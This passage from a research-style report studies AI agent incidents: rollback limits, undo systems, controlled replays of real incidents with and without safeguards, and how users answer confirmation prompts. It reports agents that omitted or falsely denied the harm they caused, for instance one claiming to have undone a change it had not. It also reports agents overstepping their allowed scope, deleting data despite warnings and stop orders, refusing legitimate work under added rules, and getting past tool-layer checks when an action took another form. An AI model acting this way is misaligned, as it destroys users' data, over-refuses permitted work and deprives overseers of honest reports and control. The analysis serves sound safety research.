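- Someone notices the damage in time.
- Restoring does not erase legitimate work done since.

Waghmare and Sufi add that whoever wants to restore the old state must be able to do so without help. Neither PocketOS nor DataTalks.Club could, so each had to wait for its hosting company. Restoring data also can't undo the disruption while it was missing, such as the weekend PocketOS's customers spent without their bookings.

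### Effects outside the snapshot

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, transferred tokens that Wang and colleagues value at $441,000. They attribute the mistake to a token amount in the wrong unit. Two news headlines they cite give the value as $250,000 and $442,000.

The owner could have restored the agent's server, files and memory to the previous day without recovering any tokens. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many independent computers, and restoring one machine from a snapshot doesn't reverse an entry in it. The owner could get the tokens back only if the recipient returned them in a new transfer.

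Companies that sell rollback acknowledge this limit. Rubrik offers a "rewind" product that reverses agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code. The manager responsible for the product, who has little reason to exaggerate its limits, warns in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's "four walls of control" are harder to undo.

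Sending a correction is a weak compensating action for sent mail. With disclosed data, a restore can look complete when it isn't. When coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories, the owners could delete the images and return each repository to its earlier state, but anyone who had already downloaded an image would still have it. A leaked password is easier to deal with than a patient's leaked medical history because the owner can replace it, though replacing it doesn't undo whatever someone did with the old one.

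Some data is outside the snapshot even though it appears to be on the user's own computer. If someone had taken a snapshot of the Mac just before Anthropic's Cowork reorganised the iCloud folder, it would have contained the same empty placeholders. Waghmare and Sufi found a smaller example in web browsers. They typed text into a form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox brought back text from a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of them brought back text from a rich-text editor. (The setups differed in other ways too, so the browsers may not be the whole explanation.)

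Restoring an agent can also cause new effects outside the snapshot. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns that rewinding can't undo outside effects. If the harness returns the agent to a point before it made a payment, the first payment stands and the agent may pay again. Banks can often recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but *ACRFence* (2026) notes that the model may generate a different number the second time, so the bank accepts a new payment. To prevent repeats, the harness has to record which actions have already gone out, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes from several recent papers.

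### Snapshots that the agent can reach

At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent's command left the owner unable to access the database or its backups. A backup is much less useful if the same credential can delete both the backup and the original.

OpenDev's hidden repository has this weakness because it is in the user's home directory. An agent that deleted the whole home directory, as one running GPT-5.6 Sol did, would delete the repository too. The software in *Planarian* is less vulnerable because it confines the agent to a sandbox and takes the snapshots from outside.

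But *Planarian* also lets the agent roll back its own work, and rollback can destroy data. In ZFS, the file system that *Planarian* uses, an ordinary rollback discards everything after the restored snapshot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that this includes the evidence of what went wrong. The paper's file system, YoloFS, keeps the abandoned changes, so a user can inspect them and an agent can reverse a mistaken rollback. Keeping them takes some disk space but seems clearly better when the agent decides what to restore.

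### Damage that nobody notices

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a development dataset on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Without checking the size of the data or the prices, the agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created several services twice. It gave no warning, and the setup appeared to be complete. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

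Deleting the unnecessary services on the first day would have repaired nearly all the damage, at a cost of roughly $13. After six months, deleting them could only stop further charges. Restoring an older snapshot wouldn't have recovered the money already paid to Microsoft, which only Microsoft could refund. That was also true on the first day, but the delay let a trivial loss grow into a serious one.

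With data loss, delay matters because companies don't keep old copies forever. Railway's new window for recovering a deleted volume is only 48 hours. A user who finds a missing table after a month may have nothing left to restore.

Users often learn what an agent did from its final message, but these messages are an unreliable source of information about damage. When Wang and colleagues replayed incidents, agents omitted or denied the harm in their final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (57 percent) and in 18 of 49 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna (37 percent). These rates come from simulated tasks and may differ in real products.

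Wang and colleagues don't separate omissions from denials. An agent that doesn't know its tests share the live database may truthfully report that the tests pass, without mentioning a deletion it is unaware of. A denial is worse because it can reassure a user who already suspects a problem. In Al Hasan and Biswas's configuration file case, the agent falsely claimed to have undone the change and said that git showed no differences. The user could disprove this only by running the comparison. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake when it told Lemkin that a restore was impossible.

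Automatic checks could shorten the delay. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) has the agent inspect its surroundings after each tool call, using rules written in plain language. Under one rule, if the agent finds that it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the task. The system detected more than 90 percent of incidents and repaired more than 95 percent across a coding agent, a robot-style agent and an agent that operates a computer's screen.

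These results are encouraging because the repair starts within one step of the mistake. However, a person or a model has to write a rule for each kind of incident, which again requires predicting what will go wrong. A rule about monthly costs might have caught the Azure database on the first day, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. The agent also checks its own work, so it may miss the same hazard both when it acts and when it checks.

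### Work done since the snapshot

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more legitimate work a restore can erase. If a shop takes 200 orders a day and on Thursday restores its database to Monday's state, the restore erases about 600 orders along with the mistake. PocketOS faced the same problem with the bookings its customers had entered over the weekend.

Waghmare and Sufi ran a small test of three ways to undo an agent's edit to a text file while keeping a later edit by someone else. They ran each method eight times, four with the later edit in a separate paragraph from the agent's and four with it on the same line.

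Restoring the saved file erased the later edit in all eight runs. A second method restores the file only if it hasn't changed since the agent's edit. It made no change in any of the eight runs, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A *three-way merge* compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and is meant to remove only the agent's change. It worked in all four runs where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four it made no change, and a person would have had to decide.

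The runs used variants of one simple file, so we can't tell from them how often merging works in practice. They still show that a rollback test can miss a loss if it only compares the result with the original. In another example from Waghmare and Sufi, an agent action created a database table, and someone later added a row to it. Undoing the action by deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the row. In git, going back one commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place.

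*EvoUndo* (2026) reports the same problem in 300 tasks that require undoing an agent's change to its own harness while keeping a later, valid change. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time, which is almost true by definition because a full restore discards everything that came later. Saving only the values the first change touched worked in 159 to 300 tasks, depending on the measure.

Running agents in parallel makes the problem more likely, because undoing one agent's changes may restore files that another agent has since edited. *ACRFence* lists reports from users of the code editor Cursor in which an undo reverted the work of unrelated agents.

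### Undo systems built for agents

Few agent systems can undo what they did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world. The more capable systems combine snapshots for local files with compensating actions, or delay outside effects until the end.

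*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. When the task ends, the system checks the edits and messages together, including where each message's content came from. If they pass, it applies the edits and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking an agent's steps together can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues based on the summary, which could expose the key. Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that led to a forbidden effect when nothing intervened. Their system stopped all 45, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

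Mohammadi and colleagues' system delays only the effects that can't be reversed. In the holiday example, the agent makes the reservations immediately, but the email waits until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the reservations and never sends the email.

| System | What it restores | Measured cost | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planarian* | Files and running programs in the sandbox, and rows in an SQL database | 1 to 3 percent more time per task | Remote services without a suitable undo; it rejects requests that it can't reverse |
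| *Cordon* | Local files | A median of 4.17 milliseconds per rollback | Messages and other outside effects after release |
| *Atomix* | Changes that have a working compensating action | Microseconds per tool call | Cancellation fees, anything others saw before the undo, and irreversible actions after release |

Time is evidently not the main obstacle to rollback, at least when a system saves only what has changed. When Guo and colleagues saved everything each time instead, system administration tasks took 20 percent longer and software build tasks took 59 percent longer. Their system covers less than the table may suggest, because they have built remote undo only for SQL databases. They also assume that nobody else changes the same remote data before a rollback. If someone did, restoring the old values could overwrite that person's work.

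The evidence that transactions improve on simpler methods is mixed. Mohammadi and colleagues had an agent handle customer requests for a simulated shop, with a 30 percent chance of a fault at each tool call. The agent completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with their system and at most 7 percent with most of the alternatives. But an agent that simply returned to a checkpoint and replayed its steps did almost as well, completing 16 of 30. Holding effects back showed an advantage in a separate email test, where their system stopped all 500 messages that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should have.

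Holding an action back limits what the agent can do next, and these tests hardly measure that limitation. While an email waits, the agent receives only a notice that the message is queued, so it can't read a reply and act on it within the same transaction. For a task that is mostly correspondence, the system would have to release each message before the agent could continue, and then it could no longer take the message back.

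Someone also has to label each tool correctly in advance. If a developer labels an email tool as reversible, the system in *Atomix* will send its messages immediately. Waghmare and Sufi drafted such labels for 536 tools. They judged that 203 change something outside the agent, and that 115 of those 203 are irreversible. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI model's help. He agreed with 75 and rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than their draft labels indicated.

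## Controlled replays of real incidents with and without safeguards

An undo system can be well designed and still fail when a language model chooses the steps. A proper test of a safeguard runs agents on the same task repeatedly, with and without it, because the same model can act differently from one run to the next. Wang and colleagues did this for many of the incidents in their catalogue. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline and has current models work through it. By their own comparison, earlier projects had replayed at most 12 agent incidents, and none had used a matched control.

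### How a replay isolates one cause

Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a claim that an agent with a certain task took a harmful action because of a certain hazard in its environment. In the Replit case, the hazard is the test suite that shares the production database, and the harmful action is running the tests.

They then build two copies of the environment. The matched control drops the hazard but keeps whatever made the action attractive, so the agent in the Replit control still has tests worth running. For a model M, the effect of the hazard H on the harm h is the difference between two probabilities:

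τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The first term is the chance of harm with the hazard in place, and the second is the chance without it. The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. Companies that share a database between testing and production may be careless in other ways too, so comparing them with more careful companies would not isolate the effect of the shared database. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions, an effect of about 18 percentage points.

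Because AI agents wrote the replays, the replays' validity depends heavily on the checks. A reckless script must cause the harm in the incident copy but not in the control, and a careful script must cause no harm in either. A program compares the files, tools and prompts of the two copies, which should differ only in the hazard. Another model, from a different vendor than the builder's, checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard and that the builder added no rule, hint or pressure that is absent from the incident report.

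After each session, a program inspects the files, database rows, payments, sent mail and network log to determine whether harm occurred. It doesn't use the agent's own account, which is sensible because agents often left the damage out of their final messages.

### How often current models repeat the mistakes

The study has 108 replays of 96 incidents. Five models ran each version of each replay at least three times: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They caused harm in 18 percent (GPT-5.6-luna) to 33 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) of incident sessions, but in at most 1 percent of control sessions, which kept the same tasks and removed the hazard. General clumsiness therefore can't explain much of the harm.

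Wrong targets, the most common cause among the real incidents, led to harm in 17 to 21 percent of sessions, depending on the model. Unchecked authority led to harm in 29 to 44 percent. Malicious or altered components led to harm in 49 to 73 percent, mostly because the user had asked the agent to install the component and the agent followed its setup steps.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89 percent of the 108 replays. The five models caused harm in 57 of them. The 89 percent also counts 23 replays in which only older or weaker models caused harm, and 16 in which harm occurred only after the researchers revised the replay, for instance by giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the product. The $441,000 wallet transfer is one of the 23. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, repeated it, but GPT-5.6-luna didn't in 60 further sessions.

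The results for a given replay are fairly stable. GPT-5.6-luna ran 15 of the replays 30 more times, and every replay that had caused harm before did so again, while the controls caused none in 600 sessions. But the result can depend a lot on who builds the replay. When GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 of the incidents without access to the originals, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 sessions on the new versions and 11 of 33 on the old ones. The overall rates were nearly the same, but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The averages are therefore much better evidence than any single replay.

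### What each kind of safeguard stopped

About half of the replays also ran with safeguards, which Wang and colleagues took from the incident reports or from the vendors' fixes. They sort these into four kinds:

- *Confirmation* by a simulated user.
- *Data-flow tracking*, which records where data came from and uses that to decide where it may go.
- *Tool-layer checks*, such as allowlists, lists of forbidden actions, narrower credentials and spending caps.
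- *Instructions or labels*, such as a rule in the system prompt or marks around text from outside. This group also includes a second model that monitors the agent's actions.

Of the 62 replays with a safeguard, 25 have an altered variant in which the same harmful action takes a different form. The table shows the number of harmful sessions out of all finished sessions.

| Safeguard | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 | DeepSeek-V4 |
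|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 27 | 0 of 33 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Data-flow tracking, altered variant | 0 of 12 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Tool-layer checks | 3 of 144 | 6 of 154 | 7 of 144 | 5 of 144 | 5 of 144 |
| Tool-layer checks, altered variant | 7 of 69 | 17 of 76 | 22 of 69 | 22 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
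| Instructions or labels | 0 of 39 | 3 of 42 | 2 of 39 | 11 of 39 | 10 of 39 |
| Instructions or labels, altered variant | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These numbers look very good for ordinary safeguards, but they are only roughly comparable to the undefended rates of 18 to 33 percent, because those rates cover all 108 replays and each row covers only some of them. In 51 of the 108 replays, none of the five models caused harm even without a safeguard. In 44 of those 51, a cheap model told to follow every instruction it read didn't cause the harm either. A safeguard tested on such a replay would get a perfect score without blocking anything.

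This probably doesn't explain the whole result. If the replays with confirmation were typical, GPT-5.6-luna would have caused harm in about five of its 27 sessions without confirmation, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about nine. The comparison of approval by tool name with approval by hash avoids the problem, because both ran on the same replay. The pooled rows can't show how much harm each safeguard removed.

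Tool-layer checks did much worse on the altered variants, with harm in 10 to 43 percent of sessions. In one replay, a check blocked the paths listed as off-limits to automated visitors in a website's `robots.txt` file. The researchers moved the data to an unlisted path, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. In another, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but it missed them when the request was for an attached spreadsheet.

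These variants matter even if nobody is attacking the agent. Websites put data at unlisted paths and colleagues ask for spreadsheets in the ordinary course of work, so a check that depends on the form of an action will sometimes miss the same action in another form. The row also combines very different measures. Changing the path can easily get around a path filter, but a credential that can't delete the production database should still prevent the deletion however the agent words its command. The 43 percent figure is therefore not the failure rate of narrow credentials.

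Data-flow tracking held up better, probably because it tracks where data came from, which a new file format doesn't change. But it was tested on few altered variants, and it addresses disclosure and planted instructions more than deleted files.

### Why the perfect score for confirmation needs care

No model caused harm in its 27 sessions with confirmation. For a single model, that result is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 12 percent, by the standard calculation used earlier for the hash test. The simulated user is a bigger source of doubt, because it approved only actions that the task had asked for. It never got tired or approved a prompt without reading it, and the researchers tried no altered variant against it.

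A real person has to decide based on what the screen shows. In the Replit replay, a developer asked to approve `make test` would probably do so, because the request doesn't mention live records. The 0 of 27 result is therefore closer to a best case for confirmation than to an estimate of how well it would work in an office.

The price of confirmation also varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in only 7 of 27 confirmed sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent waited at the confirmation or that the simulated user declined a step the task needed. The first explanation seems more likely, because the other four models completed 17 to 22 of their 27 confirmed sessions, a larger share than each completed without a defence. Evidently most of these tasks can be finished with the simulated user in place. (The confirmed and undefended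 sessions cover different replays, so confirmation may not have helped those four models either.)

### The empty files that both products deleted

Most of the replays used the researchers' own simple harness, which gives every model the same loop of actions and results. To check whether the harness distorted the results, Wang and colleagues also ran ten replays of destructive actions in two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both ran unattended, with approval prompts turned off.

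In nine of the ten replays, neither product caused harm in any session. For example, both models stopped to ask permission under the Replit code freeze. The tenth replayed the Cowork incident, in which an agent copied iCloud's empty placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code each did this in all three sessions. GPT-5.6-luna did it in 28 of 30 sessions in the researchers' harness.

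The agent probably makes this mistake so consistently because even a careful check passes. Before deleting an original, it is common to compare its *checksum*, a short number calculated from a file's contents, with that of the copy. An empty file and a perfect copy of it have the same checksum, so the agent deletes the originals with apparently good evidence that doing so is safe.

Few of the ordinary safeguards would have helped. The agent's task was to tidy the user's own folder, so neither a separate environment nor a sandbox around that folder would have stopped the deletion. A snapshot would have contained the same placeholders, and a confirmation prompt would have helped only a user who knew how iCloud stores files.

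A newer model may not need help to avoid this deletion. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not repeat it. On the 63 replays it could run, the model caused harm in 12 percent of incident sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same replays. The lower rate is encouraging, but 12 percent is still high for harm as serious as a deleted database.

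### Why the agents took the harmful step

Differences in task and environment between replays explain 75 percent of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explain 2 percent. All five models caused harm in 18 of the replays, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39.

The choice of model can still matter. The five models are all fairly recent, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that a wider range of models would differ more. Averages can also hide large differences on a single task. In the Replit replay, the five models together deleted the records in about half of the sessions, but GPT-5.6-luna never did, even in 60 repeated sessions.

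Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replays that each model repeated most reliably and changed one thing at a time to find out what in the environment leads to harm. The table shows how often harm still occurred, as a range across the five models.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
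| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |
| The user's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method exists, but the task doesn't mention it | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

(The tests of rules and safe methods used only the replays that had one.)

In the Replit replay, the note with the consequence included the fact that the tests would drop the production database. The neutral note was just as long, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement. Stating the hazard alone doesn't seem to be enough either. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm still occurred in 58 percent of sessions when the hazard was stated without the consequence, and adding the consequence nearly eliminated it.

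Somebody or something has to know about the hazard before it can write such a warning. A team that knows its tests will drop the production database should give the tests another database instead. Warnings make more sense when a tool can detect the hazard itself. For instance, a file tool could report that a document's contents are not on the disk, without anyone predicting which agent will try to move it.

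The two tests used different replays, so the weak effect of repeating a rule does not contradict the earlier table, in which instructions and labels left harm in at most 28 percent of sessions. The later test measured the effect of instructions only in the hardest cases, where the model almost always caused harm.

### When the warning was already there

The researchers also examined 208 harmful sessions one by one. They cut each session just before its first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with everything unchanged and then after a single edit. An edit might remove the task's request for the step, add a warning, or repeat a rule. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note in the same place did not.

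Of the 208 sessions, 118 had at least one identified cause. The task had asked for the harmful step in 63 sessions, and the agent had never received information about the hazard in 53, with some sessions counted in both groups. A better description of the task or the environment would probably have prevented the harm in these cases.

In 42 other sessions, the model took the harmful step in at least four of the five repeats, and no edit halved the harm, not even a warning in the last tool output before the step. Of these sessions, 22 used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 used Gemini 3.5 Flash. Wang and colleagues describe this as seeing the hazard and acting anyway. The warning was in the text the model received, but the experiment can't show whether the model treated the loss as acceptable or failed to connect the warning to its next command.

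Either way, adding text to the prompt does little in these cases, so a safeguard outside the model has to block the action. Another 14 sessions involved rare mistakes that the same model usually didn't repeat. Changing the prompt can't be expected to eliminate these mistakes entirely.

A separate review of transcripts supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files. In all 164, the agent took the harmful step without first identifying the hazard in its text. In 15 sessions, the agent quoted the evidence but didn't treat it as a risk.

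### Warnings, scope statements and rules in other tests

A warning next to the action seems to work better than one in a project's documentation. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks in sandboxed projects. In 241 of the tasks, a README, a comment or a configuration file showed that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe. The models still did harm in 82.5 percent of the runs that counted. In another 186 tasks, which had no attacker but offered an unsafe shortcut, the rate was 68.3 percent.

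We can safely conclude only that a notice somewhere in the project often fails to stop an agent, as happened in the Replit replay, where the README said that testing and production shared a database. The results don't show that warnings make agents more dangerous or that they have no effect, because the two groups contain different tasks and Hu and colleagues didn't run the same task with the warning removed. Their rates also leave out runs in which the model failed or refused unnecessarily, which raises the percentages.

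Another easy measure is to tell the agent what it may touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes 76 harmless requests, each in two versions that differ only in whether they spell out the scope of the user's consent. One request asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files and the only backup of production credentials. A careful agent deletes the temporary files and asks about the rest. In a demonstration, three of four products deleted the backup.

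Claude Code overstepped in 0 to 3.9 percent of runs with the one-paragraph scope statement and 15.8 to 21.1 percent without it, depending on which of three models it used. The benefit was smaller in a larger set of 500 scenarios that also varied other features. For one model, GLM-4.6, it fell from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Stating the scope clearly helps in some cases, but nobody yet knows how much it helps on average.

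Qu and colleagues also compared whole products. OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 percent of runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4 to 27.7 percent. The gap was widest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands and 27.7 percent in Claude Code. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its low rate wasn't merely the result of doing less.

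This is good evidence that the software around a model matters. It is weaker evidence for confirmation gates, because the products also differ in their prompts, tools and stopping rules, and nobody tested the same product with and without confirmation requests. Qu and colleagues describe their benchmark as measuring agents with the permission gate disabled, so it is hard to know what the requests contributed. In a sample that people checked, six of the 25 runs flagged for overstepping had also been flagged wrongly.

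Written rules can be more effective when they are specific. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 sets of instructions. Each set specifies when a rule applies, what the agent must not do, what it should do instead, and any exceptions. If a test exposes a bug, for example, the agent must fix the code and not weaken the test, unless the user asked for the test to be changed. The agent receives only the rules relevant to its current work, and its tool permissions stay the same.

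They tried this with Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 tasks they hadn't used to write the rules. Each task ran three times with the rules and three times without.

| Outcome (of 300 runs) | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | 207 | 80 |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0 | 58 |
| Whole task completed correctly | 65 | 105 |

The rules clearly changed the agent's behaviour and made runs take about 4 percent longer. But the agent still behaved abnormally in more than a quarter of the runs, and in almost a fifth it gave up on work it could have done safely. A tool-layer check that blocks too much also prevents safe work, but its author can determine in advance which actions it will block.

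The size of the improvement is less certain than it appears from the counts. Every task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and the rules came from failures on other tasks of the same kind. The human reviewers could also tell which runs had the rules, because the rules appear in the record. These limitations don't fully account for the fall from 207 to 80, but developers shouldn't expect the same fall on everyday tasks.

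### What a replay leaves out

The harm rate of 18 to 33 percent applies only when a hazard lies in the agent's path. Most everyday tasks presumably contain no such hazard. If one task in 1,000 did, and the agent caused harm in a quarter of those cases, the user would lose something once in 4,000 tasks. Nobody knows the real share of hazardous tasks, so the replays can't establish a product's failure rate or the number of losses a safeguard prevents in a year.

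The replays also simplify the agent's environment. Wang and colleagues modelled many services in Python, with invented data, and limited each session to between 10 and 26 turns. A real agent may have worked for hours and filled its context with earlier errors before it reaches the dangerous step. Real permissions, backups and colleagues add dangers and chances to catch a mistake. Seven of the replays also had no control that differed from the incident copy only in the hazard, so something else may have caused some of the effect measured in them.

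The most serious limit on replaying the best-known incidents is probably the missing record of what came before them. In replays of the Kiro deletion, Claude Code and Codex CLI never deleted the working environment in three sessions each, and GPT-5.6-luna never did in 30. Today's models might choose better than Kiro did, or the researchers might have guessed wrong about the instructions and tool outputs that preceded the deletion, since the public reports say little about them. Amazon could run much better tests with its own logs, including a test in which the engineer's role has the permissions that Amazon intended.

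## Confirmation prompts and interlocks in daily use

In the replays, a simulated user read every confirmation request and let no harm through. Real users read far fewer. Unlike a confirmation gate, an interlock works even if nobody is paying attention.

### What the Therac-25 lost

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal.

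*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares the Therac-25 with its predecessor, the Therac-20. The older machine had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer, AECL, didn't duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software for safety. The new machine still had interlocks for hardware faults, but they couldn't be counted on to catch software errors.

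The Therac-20 contained one of the Therac-25's software errors, the one implicated in the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed it in the Therac-20 because that machine's hardware interlocks prevented injuries. The two machines differed in other ways too, but this is unusually direct evidence that the interlocks mattered.

AECL's safety analysis in 1983 apparently ignored programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. AECL also made confirmation easier by letting operators press the return key to indicate that the treatment data were correct. Leveson and Turner say this improved usability at the expense of safety, though they consider the interface a side issue in the accidents.

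AECL's later fixes included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, so it didn't depend on finding every bug first.

The circuit was useful because it didn't depend on the program whose mistakes it had to catch. Software can have that independence too, which matters because almost every interlock for an agent is software. Hardware can also lose it. About thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. An agent has an equivalent weakness when only the model enforces a safety rule.

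### The instruction that OpenClaw lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose mail OpenClaw deleted, asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and a screenshot of the conversation. According to Fortune (2026), this arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox.

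Her real inbox was much bigger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness sometimes has to *compact* a long conversation into a summary. Yue says this is how her instruction disappeared.

The agent began deleting mail. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except mail on a list to keep. Over about three minutes, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Wang and colleagues report that she lost more than 200 emails, while Fortune reports that she lost her entire inbox.

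Compaction could explain why the agent started but not why it carried on after new messages told it to stop. The harness may have held those messages back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway; the screenshot doesn't show which.

Yue had told the agent to "confirm before acting", but she was relying on the model to follow that instruction. A confirmation gate in the harness, requiring approval for every command that deletes mail, would have prompted her even if the model no longer had her instruction. An interlock, such as a credential that could read mail but not delete it, would have been safer still, because the agent could then only have made suggestions.

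The weeks of testing gave her little protection because the test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction. A rule in the prompt can work in every test and still be lost in compaction when the agent handles more data.

### How users answer prompts

Coding products have permission gates, and their vendors have published figures on how people use them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, while the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent.

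A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But plans come up less often than requests, and users often have opinions about the approach, so many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger.

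Better evidence comes from an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to prompts as they see more of them. It may also reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start. Either way, fatigue can't be the main problem, because over 80 percent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might do better on their own projects. But they might do worse with a command like `make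 test`, which doesn't look dangerous.

Many users stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About half of the active command-line users had written their own rule to allow shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow everything that starts with an interpreter such as `python`, which amounts to nearly the same thing. (If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.)

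OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users in internal traffic allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of the agent with its safeguards off.

Experience seems to make people more permissive. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Some of this increase may come from cautious users giving up on the product.

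Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Neither reason is clearly about preventing harm. Users also have to interrupt in time, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

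### How many harmful requests get through

If a user answers N confirmation prompts, a share h of them is for harmful actions, and the user catches a share c of those, then roughly N × h × (1 − c) harmful actions get through.

Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. At 100 a day over 20 working days, N is 2,000 a month. The harmful share, h, is much harder to estimate. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval, and an automated reviewer denied seven of those, or about 1 in 100. That rate is probably too high for h because some denied actions would have done no damage, so the table also includes two lower values.

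| Harmful share of prompts | Harmful requests a month | Approved by a user who rejects 3% at random | Approved at the testers' average (13.6% caught) | Approved if 89% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
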